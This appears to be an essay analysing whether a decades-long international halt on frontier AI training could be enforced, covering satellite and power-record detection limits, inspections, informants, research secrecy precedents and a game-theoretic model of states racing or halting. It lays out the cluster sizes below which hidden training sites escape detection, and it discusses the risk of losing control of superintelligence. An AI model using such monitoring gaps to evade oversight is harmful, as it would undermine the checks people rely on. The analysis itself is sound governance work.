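Hidden sites are harder to monitor because inspectors don't know whether any exist. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

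If no new chips leak and the limit on training stays fixed, governments need to search only once, when the agreement begins. But in a halt of several decades, the limit would have to fall as methods improved, and governments would have to search again for smaller clusters each time it fell.

### Satellites and power records

The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a large site needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they would need an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the site fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from outside.

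The evidence for the exact detection limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Those results fit any limit between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but nobody was trying to hide the test sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their short summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, says a halt seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though deliberate concealment may raise that figure.

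Power records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a power company can easily spot a constant load of 10 megawatts. But it can't tell from the load alone that the customer is training AI, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

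A site with about 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Suppose a program could classify these businesses correctly 99% of the time from their power use. If one in a million were a hidden training site, the program would probably flag it, along with about 10,000 innocent businesses for every million checked. Investigators would need other evidence to choose which ones to inspect.

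The existing proposals for a halt set their limits well below what satellites can find. The MIRI draft treaty starts monitoring at 16 H100s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's list of thresholds, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for about 100 H100s or more, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* for about 1,000 or more. Below 10,000 H100s, all three would have to depend on owners' declarations, chip records and people who report violations.

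### Inspectors and informants

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images, customs records and payments without the permission of the country it is monitoring, but it needs that country's consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Chips that report their own location or use require the manufacturers' cooperation.

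Most of these methods have precedents. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 nuclear inspections a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put numbered seals on containers of nuclear material so they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection at short notice. These arrangements would suit a few hundred large data centres, but visiting every data centre above 100 kilowatts once a year would take at least 10,000 inspections.

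Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. They think self-reporting chips could be very effective, but the chips already in use lack the necessary features. The closest precedent they found is a line of Nvidia gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

A government can know where a data centre is without knowing what it computes. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outside observation shows only the broad shape of another country's activity, such as its investment in chips and power. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but that this would probably be possible after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware inside data centres, plus a jointly verified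 data centre that could check the results without exposing either side's secrets. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so their rules would apply to small data centres too.

A halt that permits inference would depend heavily on this technology. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* points out that monitoring gets harder if data centres can keep running existing models, because a busy data centre is then not evidence of a violation. A government that signed such a halt tomorrow might have to spend several years relying on human inspectors or switching off the chips it couldn't check.

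Informants can reveal projects that satellites miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 for misusing customers' money, and the three informants who exposed it later received $83 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, along with legal protection and regular private interviews so that employees can speak safely.

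Rewards work much better against large projects. If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people has less than a 2% chance of staying secret for that year, while one known to five has a 90% chance. People don't decide independently, and a government can choose loyal staff, but large projects would still be much harder to keep secret.

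### How long dangerous runs stay large enough to find

Suppose a dangerous run takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. This is a hundred times the figure in most of the earlier illustrations, and about twice the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the size above which both Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would ban training. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year per H100, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The compute needed would therefore have to fall by a factor of 7.7 before the site could finish the run within a year. In general,

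years until a site is large enough = log(10²⁷ ÷ FLOP the site can do in a year) ÷ log(a)

where a is, as before, the yearly factor for algorithms.

| Size of site | Approximate power | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 1.6 | Years if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 6 | 14 | 36 |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 8 | 18 | 47 |
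| One RTX 4060 gaming card | a few hundred watts | 13 | 31 | 81 |

The last row is based only on speed. One such card doesn't have enough memory to train a large model, so home computers would probably become dangerous later than the row shows.

At the historical rate of 3x a year, satellites would stop being enough after about two years, and sixteen chips would be enough to train a dangerous model six years after that. At 1.2x, the optimistic end of the earlier estimate for a halt with controls on research, satellites would be enough for about eleven years, and sixteen-chip clusters would become dangerous after 47. If intelligence agencies could reliably find sites a tenth as large, detection would keep working for about two more years at the faster rate and nearly thirteen more at the slower one.

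These results depend heavily on how much compute a dangerous run is assumed to need at the start of the halt. If it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 H100s could finish it in about a month, and satellites would be inadequate from the first day. At a rate of 1.2× per year, a hundredfold error in the starting figure moves every date by 25 years.

The table also assumes that chips stop improving. Satellites and power records can reveal a site's heat and electricity use, but new chips have been doing about 40% more work per watt each year. If that continued and a violator could get the new chips, a 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of almost 290,000 H100s after ten years. Even if the compute needed for a dangerous run fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the run would fit into a 10-megawatt site after about four years instead of eleven. A halt that relies on satellites therefore also needs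 strict control of new chips.

### What governments would have to watch

As long as a dangerous training run needs more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, governments mainly have to inspect large data centres and other industrial sites with similar power use, of which there are probably a few thousand worldwide. Inspectors would examine equipment and records and interview staff, but they would have no reason to enter private homes or read ordinary people's messages. The difficulty would be political, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into secret and military facilities.

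As the size of site needed for training shrank from 10,000 H100-equivalents to sixteen, governments would have to keep a register of small clusters, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty. Sixteen H100s with cooling use about as much electricity as two home car chargers, so power records would help little. Investigators would rely on sales and customs records, reports from banks, informants and visits to business premises. If every H100-equivalent that smaller owners held at the end of 2025 were in a cluster of sixteen, governments would have to register about 210,000 clusters.

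Many free countries already accept comparable rules in other areas. American banks have to report suspicious payments to the government. But most of the universities and businesses on a chip register would be doing nothing wrong, and inspectors would still learn a good deal about their research. Independent judges could require a specific reason for each search, but that would make it harder to find a chip owner who had never appeared in any record.

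Once a gaming card was enough for illicit training, governments would have to control home computers. They could ban the sale of powerful cards and buy back those already in use. Buying back 100 million cards at about $300 each would cost $30 billion. People could still use older processors, which are fast enough for most everyday purposes. But some owners would keep their cards, and finding them might require searching homes.

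Some supporters of a halt suggest making AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new code that several authorities have jointly approved. The same mechanism in gaming cards could restrict people's computers without recording what they did. Governments would have to introduce it long before gaming cards became dangerous, since older cards would keep working without a code. Anyone who controlled the codes could also shut down the computers of a newspaper or an opposition party.

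### The cost of watching everyone

Nick Bostrom described a more extreme possibility in 2019 while arguing for the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing its misuse. In his example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that at $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

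The total is about right for today's world. For 8.3 billion people, $140 each comes to $1.16 trillion a year, slightly less than 1% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. But Bostrom gave $140 as a level the system's price might fall to, and two of its main costs could easily be higher.

One cost is human labour. Suppose the AI flags each person once a month, an officer spends five minutes on each case, and an officer costs $20,000 a year. This would take about 4.6 million officers and cost $11 per person a year. If the AI flagged each person once a day, it would take 140 million officers and cost around $340 per person, more than twice the entire budget. The cost therefore stays low only if the AI raises very few false alarms.

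The other is computing. If one H100 could analyse the recordings of 100 people at once, watching everyone would take 83 million H100s, more than all the AI computing power in the world in late 2026. If each chip cost $26,000 and lasted five years, the chips and their electricity would cost about $64 a person each year, nearly half the budget. The chips would also be dangerous, because together they could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about eight hours. Governments would have to use inference-only chips or guard the monitoring system at least as closely as any data centre.

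Body cameras are also poorly suited to finding training runs. Bostrom was mainly thinking of people preparing physical attacks, such as by building a weapon, but someone who starts a training run may not touch the computer again for weeks. Bostrom noted that the cameras would show everything people typed and had on their screens, but the AI would still have to distinguish forbidden training from a great deal of ordinary programming. Controlling computers directly would be cheaper and more precise, and would expose much less of people's lives.

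Bostrom didn't recommend building this system. He acknowledged that its dangers include helping despots stay in power, and he didn't say whether the benefits outweighed the dangers overall. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his argument, points out that he considered mass surveillance necessary only against particular threats, such as a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions.

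The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups can do more and more damage. He hasn't seen data showing this, and he warns that "bad cases make bad law". Measurements do show that the cost of training a given model is falling, which is roughly the kind of trend he asks for, but they don't show that small groups will be able to train a catastrophic model. A government should want better evidence of that before it monitors everyone.

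### Would a long halt lead to tyranny?

Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett cited in earlier sections, gives the fullest version of this objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on about 12 watts. He infers from an estimate of the brain's computing power that people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which then cost about $1 million. Raising the price of hardware by 1,000% might delay this by only a decade, because the price of computing has halved every two or three years. He concludes that sustaining a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", though he calls this uncertain. He has also conceded that steadily tightening ordinary regulation might hold AI back for about fifty years.

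He worries that the damage would outlast the halt. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and he thinks habits of distrust formed under a global police state could persist in the same way. Matthew Barnett would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that one is.

Nora Belrose, another critic of a halt, adds that the institutions needed to enforce one worldwide could make global tyranny permanent. She considers that an existential catastrophe, so she thinks a halt could replace one existential risk with another. This is the strongest reason to worry about even a well-intentioned system. People can usually flee a tyrannical country or get help from outside it, but they could do neither if the same power ruled everywhere.

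Supporters of a halt reply that controlling chips would not have to be more totalitarian than controlling nuclear weapons. Inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, governments track uranium and plutonium, and most people never notice. Supporters also doubt that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because any institution has to persuade each new generation to maintain it.

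The nuclear comparison is convincing as long as dangerous training runs need large data centres. The sites would be few and hard to hide, and inspections would mostly affect companies and governments. Enforcing a halt wouldn't require repression, though a country could use the halt as an excuse for it. The argument that a halt would lead to tyranny is therefore weak at this stage, unless states would need a world government just to agree on inspections, and the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow suggest that they wouldn't.

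The comparison gets weaker as dangerous runs shrink, because the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb hasn't shrunk in the same way. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If that amount had fallen by a factor of 1.2 a year, it would be less than two grams after 47 years, and finding all of it would require a much more intrusive system. The reply still partly holds when small clusters become dangerous, since free countries can register specialised equipment and search premises with a warrant. How well civil liberties survived would depend on the courts and on whether governments used the records for other purposes.

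Those who fear tyranny have the stronger case once home computers can train dangerous AI. Recalling gaming cards would be much less intrusive than the camera surveillance Bostrom describes, but it would miss some cards, and one might be enough for a breach. A government determined to prevent every breach would then have a reason to search homes and monitor private activity without suspicion. Most democracies would probably refuse to do this, so the halt would fail before it led to tyranny.

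This stage might be distant. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.2 a year, reaching it would take around eighty years, which is longer than most proposed halts. At a factor of 3, it would take about thirteen. But slowing progress to 1.2 would require limits on what researchers may study and publish from the beginning of the halt. Supporters who hope to avoid surveillance of homes would have to accept this different loss of freedom decades earlier.

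## Can expertise and publication be controlled for decades?

To hold algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, governments would have to stop most of the people who now produce it and keep others from replacing them. In his June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions, Scher looks for ways one government could check that another was doing this. He leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

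Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and data centres unknown to inspectors. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek generally obeys the law and is easy to find, but could make rapid progress if it cheated. Academics and others with few resources might continue out of conviction, but Scher expects them to advance slowly, if at all, unless one of them finds a completely new approach.

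Few people can currently advance frontier AI. Scher's estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. The number greatly affects how many officials enforcement would need. If each official can interview 200 people a year, interviewing 30,000 researchers annually would take 150 officials, while interviewing 30 million engineers would take 150,000.

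### Watching the researchers

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, which he groups by what they target. The table gives examples from each group.

| Target | Number | Has a precedent | Untested or unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for informants; spying; interviews with staff, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Lie detectors; search warrants from an international judge |
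| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident inspectors, as in US nuclear plants since 1978; review of research plans, as for clinical trials | AI systems that read research code and report violations |
| Declared chips | 5 | Software that detects unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in cloud data centres | Proof that training data follows the rules; chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Secrecy about nuclear weapon design; export controls on hacking software, added in 2013 | Training models that are useful but can't do AI research |

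A precedent doesn't guarantee that a method works. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection. The CIA gives its staff polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that these are reliable for screening. The closest precedent for chips that run only approved models is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor record.

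He expects informants and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review, which could protect trade secrets by showing a human inspector only the suspected violations. But the reviewing AI would have to resist manipulation by the people it was checking, and inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed all the code.

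One of his more promising ideas is to examine the methods used in permitted training runs. A group that invented something on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on a large one. If inspectors reviewed the code for every run on large clusters, they could recognise an unapproved method. This wouldn't stop someone from using the method on hidden chips, which is why Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Hidden centres become more dangerous once AI systems can do the research, because a violator no longer has to recruit experts who might talk.

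Scher guesses that prison sentences, stigma and the loss of investment would reduce the effort going into frontier research to about 1% to 10% of its earlier level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. If progress slowed in proportion, a field that had been improving threefold a year would improve by a factor of about 1.12 a year (3^0.1) with a tenth of the effort, and 1.01 with a hundredth. Progress probably wouldn't slow that much, because researchers in a crowded field duplicate much of each other's work. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, the factor would be about 1.4 a year, which is too fast for a thirty-year halt. AI systems could also do some of the missing researchers' work.

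### What is already public

No treaty could recall what researchers have already published. The paper that introduced the transformer has been online since 2017, DeepSeek has described in detail how it trained V3, and textbooks explain the mathematics. Most researchers build their models with free software libraries, which are stored on computers all over the world. A program that trains a small language model may need only a few hundred lines of code.

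Model weights are just as hard to recall, since even the largest open-weight models fit on a portable drive. Governments could make websites take the files down, which would hinder casual users, but a determined violator would only need to find one surviving copy.

Governments could still protect what companies haven't published, including their best training methods and data. These may be valuable, since some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, as mentioned earlier. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.2 a year, closing a 61-fold gap would take about 22 years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would take less than four. But public methods are probably much better than the worst developer's, so the real delay would be shorter.

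Scher warns that such secrets are hard to keep because many are small. An engineer can remember a trick that took a company months to find, and foreign intelligence services may already have some of these secrets. Security would therefore delay a secret project at the start, but it couldn't assure anyone years later that the project had made no further progress.

### How the bomb might be forgotten

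Written instructions often leave out skills that a reader needs to follow them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which they defined as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Riding a bicycle takes knowledge of this kind, since few riders could explain how they do it. If bomb designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of the bomb instead of copying it, and in that limited sense the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons.

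The evidence comes mainly from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design used at Nagasaki. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and they wrote a manual from memory, but their copy took five years. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the British never learned to cast the explosive charges in exactly the right shape and filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

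Later programmes had similar trouble. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design but needed several years to master the explosive system. Iraq bought modern equipment and collected the published science, but after more than a decade of work it still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

This evidence has some weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie acknowledges. Nearly all these countries had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Every other country's first test seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the missing skills were essential. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had. And a country that starts again after disarmament would already know that a bomb is possible.

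In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but probably won't stop it. MacKenzie similarly compares the lack of such knowledge to friction. He thinks the delay could still be valuable, because intelligence agencies might discover a project before it succeeded.

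### What AI researchers would forget

Machine learning depends less on this kind of skill than bomb design does. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb, and Soviet engineers still had to learn to cast the metal and explosives. Someone who copies a training program has a program that already works. Dennis observes that tacit knowledge often gets built into equipment. Early users of PCR, a method for copying DNA, needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it. AI researchers have put many of their methods into free software from the start.

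Training AI models also takes far less time and material to practice than designing nuclear weapons did. The Los Alamos designers used over 20,000 explosive castings in eighteen months of tests. A student with one H100 can train a small model in an afternoon, see how well it predicts text, and try again the same evening. The MIRI draft treaty leaves training below 10²² FLOP unsupervised, so people could legally keep doing this for the whole halt.

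Engineers couldn't practise frontier training during a halt. An engineer on a run with 16,000 chips has to keep the run going while chips or their memory fail about four times a day. Other engineers learn to recognise a run that is about to become unstable, or a data mixture that will perform worse than expected at full scale. Researchers have written some of this down, but much of it probably exists only in the judgement of a few teams. After thirty years, most of those people would have retired, and the rest would have been out of practice for decades.

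The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that by the end, younger staff had come to trust their computer programs completely, especially as experienced colleagues left. Later tests showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons. A later generation of AI researchers who had trained only small models might be just as overconfident about the results of a large training run. If they had few chips, a failed run could set them back months.

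Legal work in related fields would keep more of the skill alive than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies. MacKenzie notes that nuclear power gives engineers experience with plutonium and uranium that would help them build a bomb. Under a halt, companies would still operate large data centres for inference, and some would train medical or scientific models with permission. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about the weapons. A halt that keeps the data centres and most of the companies would leave much of the equivalent system for AI in place.

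The other is AI itself. A bomb designer's judgement is lost when the designer dies, but a model downloaded in 2026 would work just as well in 2056 if someone had a machine to run it on. Developers have trained current models on a vast number of research papers and programs, and have also had them practise writing and fixing code. These models could tutor a beginner or find the fault in a failed experiment. They may contain little of what companies never published about frontier training, so some expertise would still disappear.

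Forgetting would therefore protect a halt mainly in its first decades, against a state that wanted to repeat a very large run. It would protect less as better methods made dangerous runs smaller. A violator who needs only sixteen chips doesn't have to know how to manage 16,000, and can learn most of the necessary skills by practicing legally on a similar machine.

### Nuclear secrets

Governments have tried to control dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons unless officials had released it. People call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1950 officials objected to an article about the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American, and the magazine burned 3,000 printed copies.

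The law had its only real test in court in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, largely from public sources, and the magazine The Progressive planned to print his article. A federal judge stopped publication that March. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, whereas one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's online encyclopedia of free-speech law. Other publications then printed the information, according to the same entry, and the government gave up. The Progressive published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the law was constitutional, and it remains in force.

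The central idea of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print for almost three decades after its invention in 1951, although five countries had built the weapon by then. Morland's article did little obvious harm when it published the idea, because a reader still needed an atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, and plutonium to make the atomic bomb. A leaked AI training method would do more damage because it would also reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

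### Secret inventions

The United States also restricts inventions that private citizens submit for patents. It first did this during the First World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the practice permanent. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), the patent office screens applications and sends suspicious ones to a defence or other agency. If the agency thinks publication would harm national security, the government orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of their patent rights. In peacetime the government has to renew each order every year.

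Renewal of invention secrecy orders seems close to automatic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows 6,471 orders in effect at the end of the 2024 financial year, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies lifted only 81 orders from 2020 through 2024, out of roughly 6,000 in effect at any time.

Governments can evidently maintain this kind of control for over seventy years. But most of the orders apply to government staff and contractors, who have already accepted secrecy. Agencies imposed an average of only 15 orders a year on private inventors over the same period, and none in 2024. The system also depends on inventors applying for patents before they publish. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 made it less effective by giving inventors more freedom to publish first and apply later. AI researchers often publish within weeks of finishing their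 work and never seek a patent, so governments would need to review their papers directly.

### Codes and ciphers

Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI, since its methods are also mathematics and software. During the Cold War, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. It also tried secrecy orders. In 1978 it imposed one on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after he and his university protested.

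The export controls lasted longer but became less effective as computers spread. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press had by then printed the program's entire source code as a book, because the rules treated paper more leniently than disks. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech.

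Businesses also opposed the controls. American companies had to sell weakened products abroad while foreign competitors could sell strong ones, and online shopping needed good encryption everywhere. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

The cryptography controls came mainly from one country and its allies, and foreigners could write the same programs legally. A treaty halting AI development that included nearly every advanced country would leave fewer places where such work was legal. But AI has even more commercial value than encryption did, and a method can still fit in a short program that anyone can copy. This history makes it doubtful that governments could suppress a useful method for decades once someone had released it. They would have a better chance of reducing the number of new methods, as long as most researchers accepted the ban.

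### Free speech and lost research

American law distinguishes between punishing harmful conduct and stopping publication in advance, known as prior restraint. Courts rarely allow prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

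Few AI papers would meet that test on their own. If a hundred papers each reduced the compute needed for training by 1%, together they would reduce it by a factor of about 2.7, yet a judge would see little danger in any one of them. A government could more easily defend in court a ban on certain experiments, a withdrawal of funding or a limit on training runs, because these measures restrict conduct rather than speech. China could censor papers far more easily, so the same treaty might restrict publication much more there.

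Researchers would also need to know what the rules forbid. The US patent office's list of sensitive topics is secret, and Nestor complains that private inventors get almost no useful warning. The most recent public version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Under an AI treaty, violators could use a precise, public list to find the most promising ideas, while a vague or secret list would lead cautious scientists to avoid a much wider range of work than the treaty required.

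Much of that work would be harmless or useful. A method that makes language models cheaper to train may also help to predict the shape of proteins, and researchers who study how to make AI safe often need to experiment with training. Nobody has a good estimate of how much would be lost by restricting it. Agencies rarely lift secrecy orders, which suggests that officials would tend to keep a restriction after the reason for it had gone, since they would be blamed for a breach but not for a medicine that was never developed.

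### Researchers who leave or resent the ban

Some researchers would move to countries outside the treaty. Even a few could matter, because they would take their skills with them. Dennis recounts that when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) in Washington in the 1930s, he hired a graduate of the laboratory that had invented it to make sure it worked. If 1% of 30,000 AI researchers emigrated to the same country, that country would gain 300 specialists. Treaty members could bar people with sensitive knowledge from leaving, but that would be a severe measure against people who had committed no crime.

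Paying AI researchers to stay would be cheaper than the likely alternatives. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to give former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. Supporting 30,000 AI researchers at $300,000 each would cost $9 billion a year, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate for buying all of the smaller owners' chips. However, some AI researchers earn much more than $300,000, and the money might not satisfy those who care more about the work than the salary.

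People whose life's work had become illegal would have reason to resent it, especially if inspectors also monitored their computers and employment. Physicists reacted this way to wartime controls. In September 1945 Samuel Allison, a leader of the bomb project, said that nuclear scientists might turn to studying the colour of butterfly wings if the government didn't remove its restrictions. Besides the injustice to researchers, their resentment would make a halt harder to enforce, because Scher's best method for finding secret projects relies on researchers reporting their colleagues. They would be more willing to do this if they believed the research was dangerous and the rules were fair. Scher also warns that officials could misuse some of the mechanisms to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

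Governments would also have to keep some people practised in frontier training. Inspectors can't recognise a forbidden method unless they understand it, and after thirty years few would have seen frontier training. Gusterson (2005) describes a similar difficulty in American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing ended, when designers worried about changes as minor as a new glue in an old bomb because they couldn't test the result. A treaty body could preserve its expertise by letting a small staff run supervised experiments. They would then be among the few people with recent experience of dangerous research, so the treaty body would have to watch them more closely than anyone else.

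## Do states and companies gain more from defecting as time passes?

Controls on chips and research make defection harder, but a long halt also needs governments and companies that keep choosing to obey. A possible defector has to weigh what a forbidden system would be worth against the cost of training it and the consequences of getting caught. Roughly, defection pays when

(1 − p) × gain − p × penalty > cost

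where p is the chance that others discover the project in time to stop it.

The cost of an illicit training run falls every year as methods improve. This matters little to the United States or China, which could afford a $1 billion run on the first day of the halt, but it lets more actors afford one. If chips stop improving and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, a run that achieves the same result costs $10 million after 25 years, which many mid-sized companies could pay. At a factor of 1.6 a year, the cost falls that far in about ten years.

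A state probably gains more from defecting as time passes. Its rivals would have no AI projects of their own to respond with, and alignment research done during the halt would make a forbidden system seem safer to build. A company would find it harder to profit from defecting, because it couldn't openly sell a model it wasn't allowed to train. It would have to use the model quietly, perhaps to trade shares, or find a government willing to protect it. Most companies would do better by lobbying to end the halt.

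The chance of punishment falls as training sites shrink below the size that inspectors can find. Its severity depends on the violator, since courts can imprison a company's managers or dissolve the company, but nobody can punish a nuclear power that way. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation if treaty members can't switch off each other's chips. A country might care less about its reputation if it expected superintelligence to free it from depending on trade.

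### A game between two states

These trends all favour defection, but a violator would also suffer if it lost control of what it built. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) included that danger in a game-theoretic model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, to find out when self-interest alone would lead both to accept a halt.

Each state chooses once whether to race or halt. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a risk r of losing control, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15% based on surveys of AI researchers. When technological uncertainty, σ, is high, a lead in capability has less effect on who wins.

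If its rival halts, a state prefers to halt too when

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the chance that the rival wins if both halt. Take two evenly matched states (q = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.1. A mutual halt is then stable if both governments think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. But if the rival is already racing, a state prefers to halt only when C is above about 8.9.

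Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 each halts whatever the other does. Between those values, a mutual halt and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other. When one state is far ahead, it can also happen that the frontrunner halts and the laggard races. The table applies the formula to variations on the example.

| Change to the example | C needed for a mutual halt |
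|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 |
| Risk of losing control in a race falls to 5% | 2.9 |
| One state has almost no chance of winning unless it races | 4.2, for that state |

The price of training doesn't appear in these payoffs, so cheaper training matters mainly by increasing the number of states able to compete. Most newcomers would be laggards, who expect little from complying with a halt and therefore need the strongest fear of catastrophe to do so. Every capable government would also have to be afraid enough to comply. If each had a 95% chance of being so, independently of the others, there would be a 90% chance that two governments were both willing to halt, but only a 36% chance that twenty all were. Roussel and colleagues also expect a halt to be possible under fewer conditions with more players,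 though they haven't modelled this.

Progress in safety research could make the halt harder to sustain. If it cut the risk in a race from 15% to 5%, governments would have to fear losing control almost twice as much for the halt to stay stable. Technological uncertainty might also fall if researchers came to agree on how to build superintelligence.

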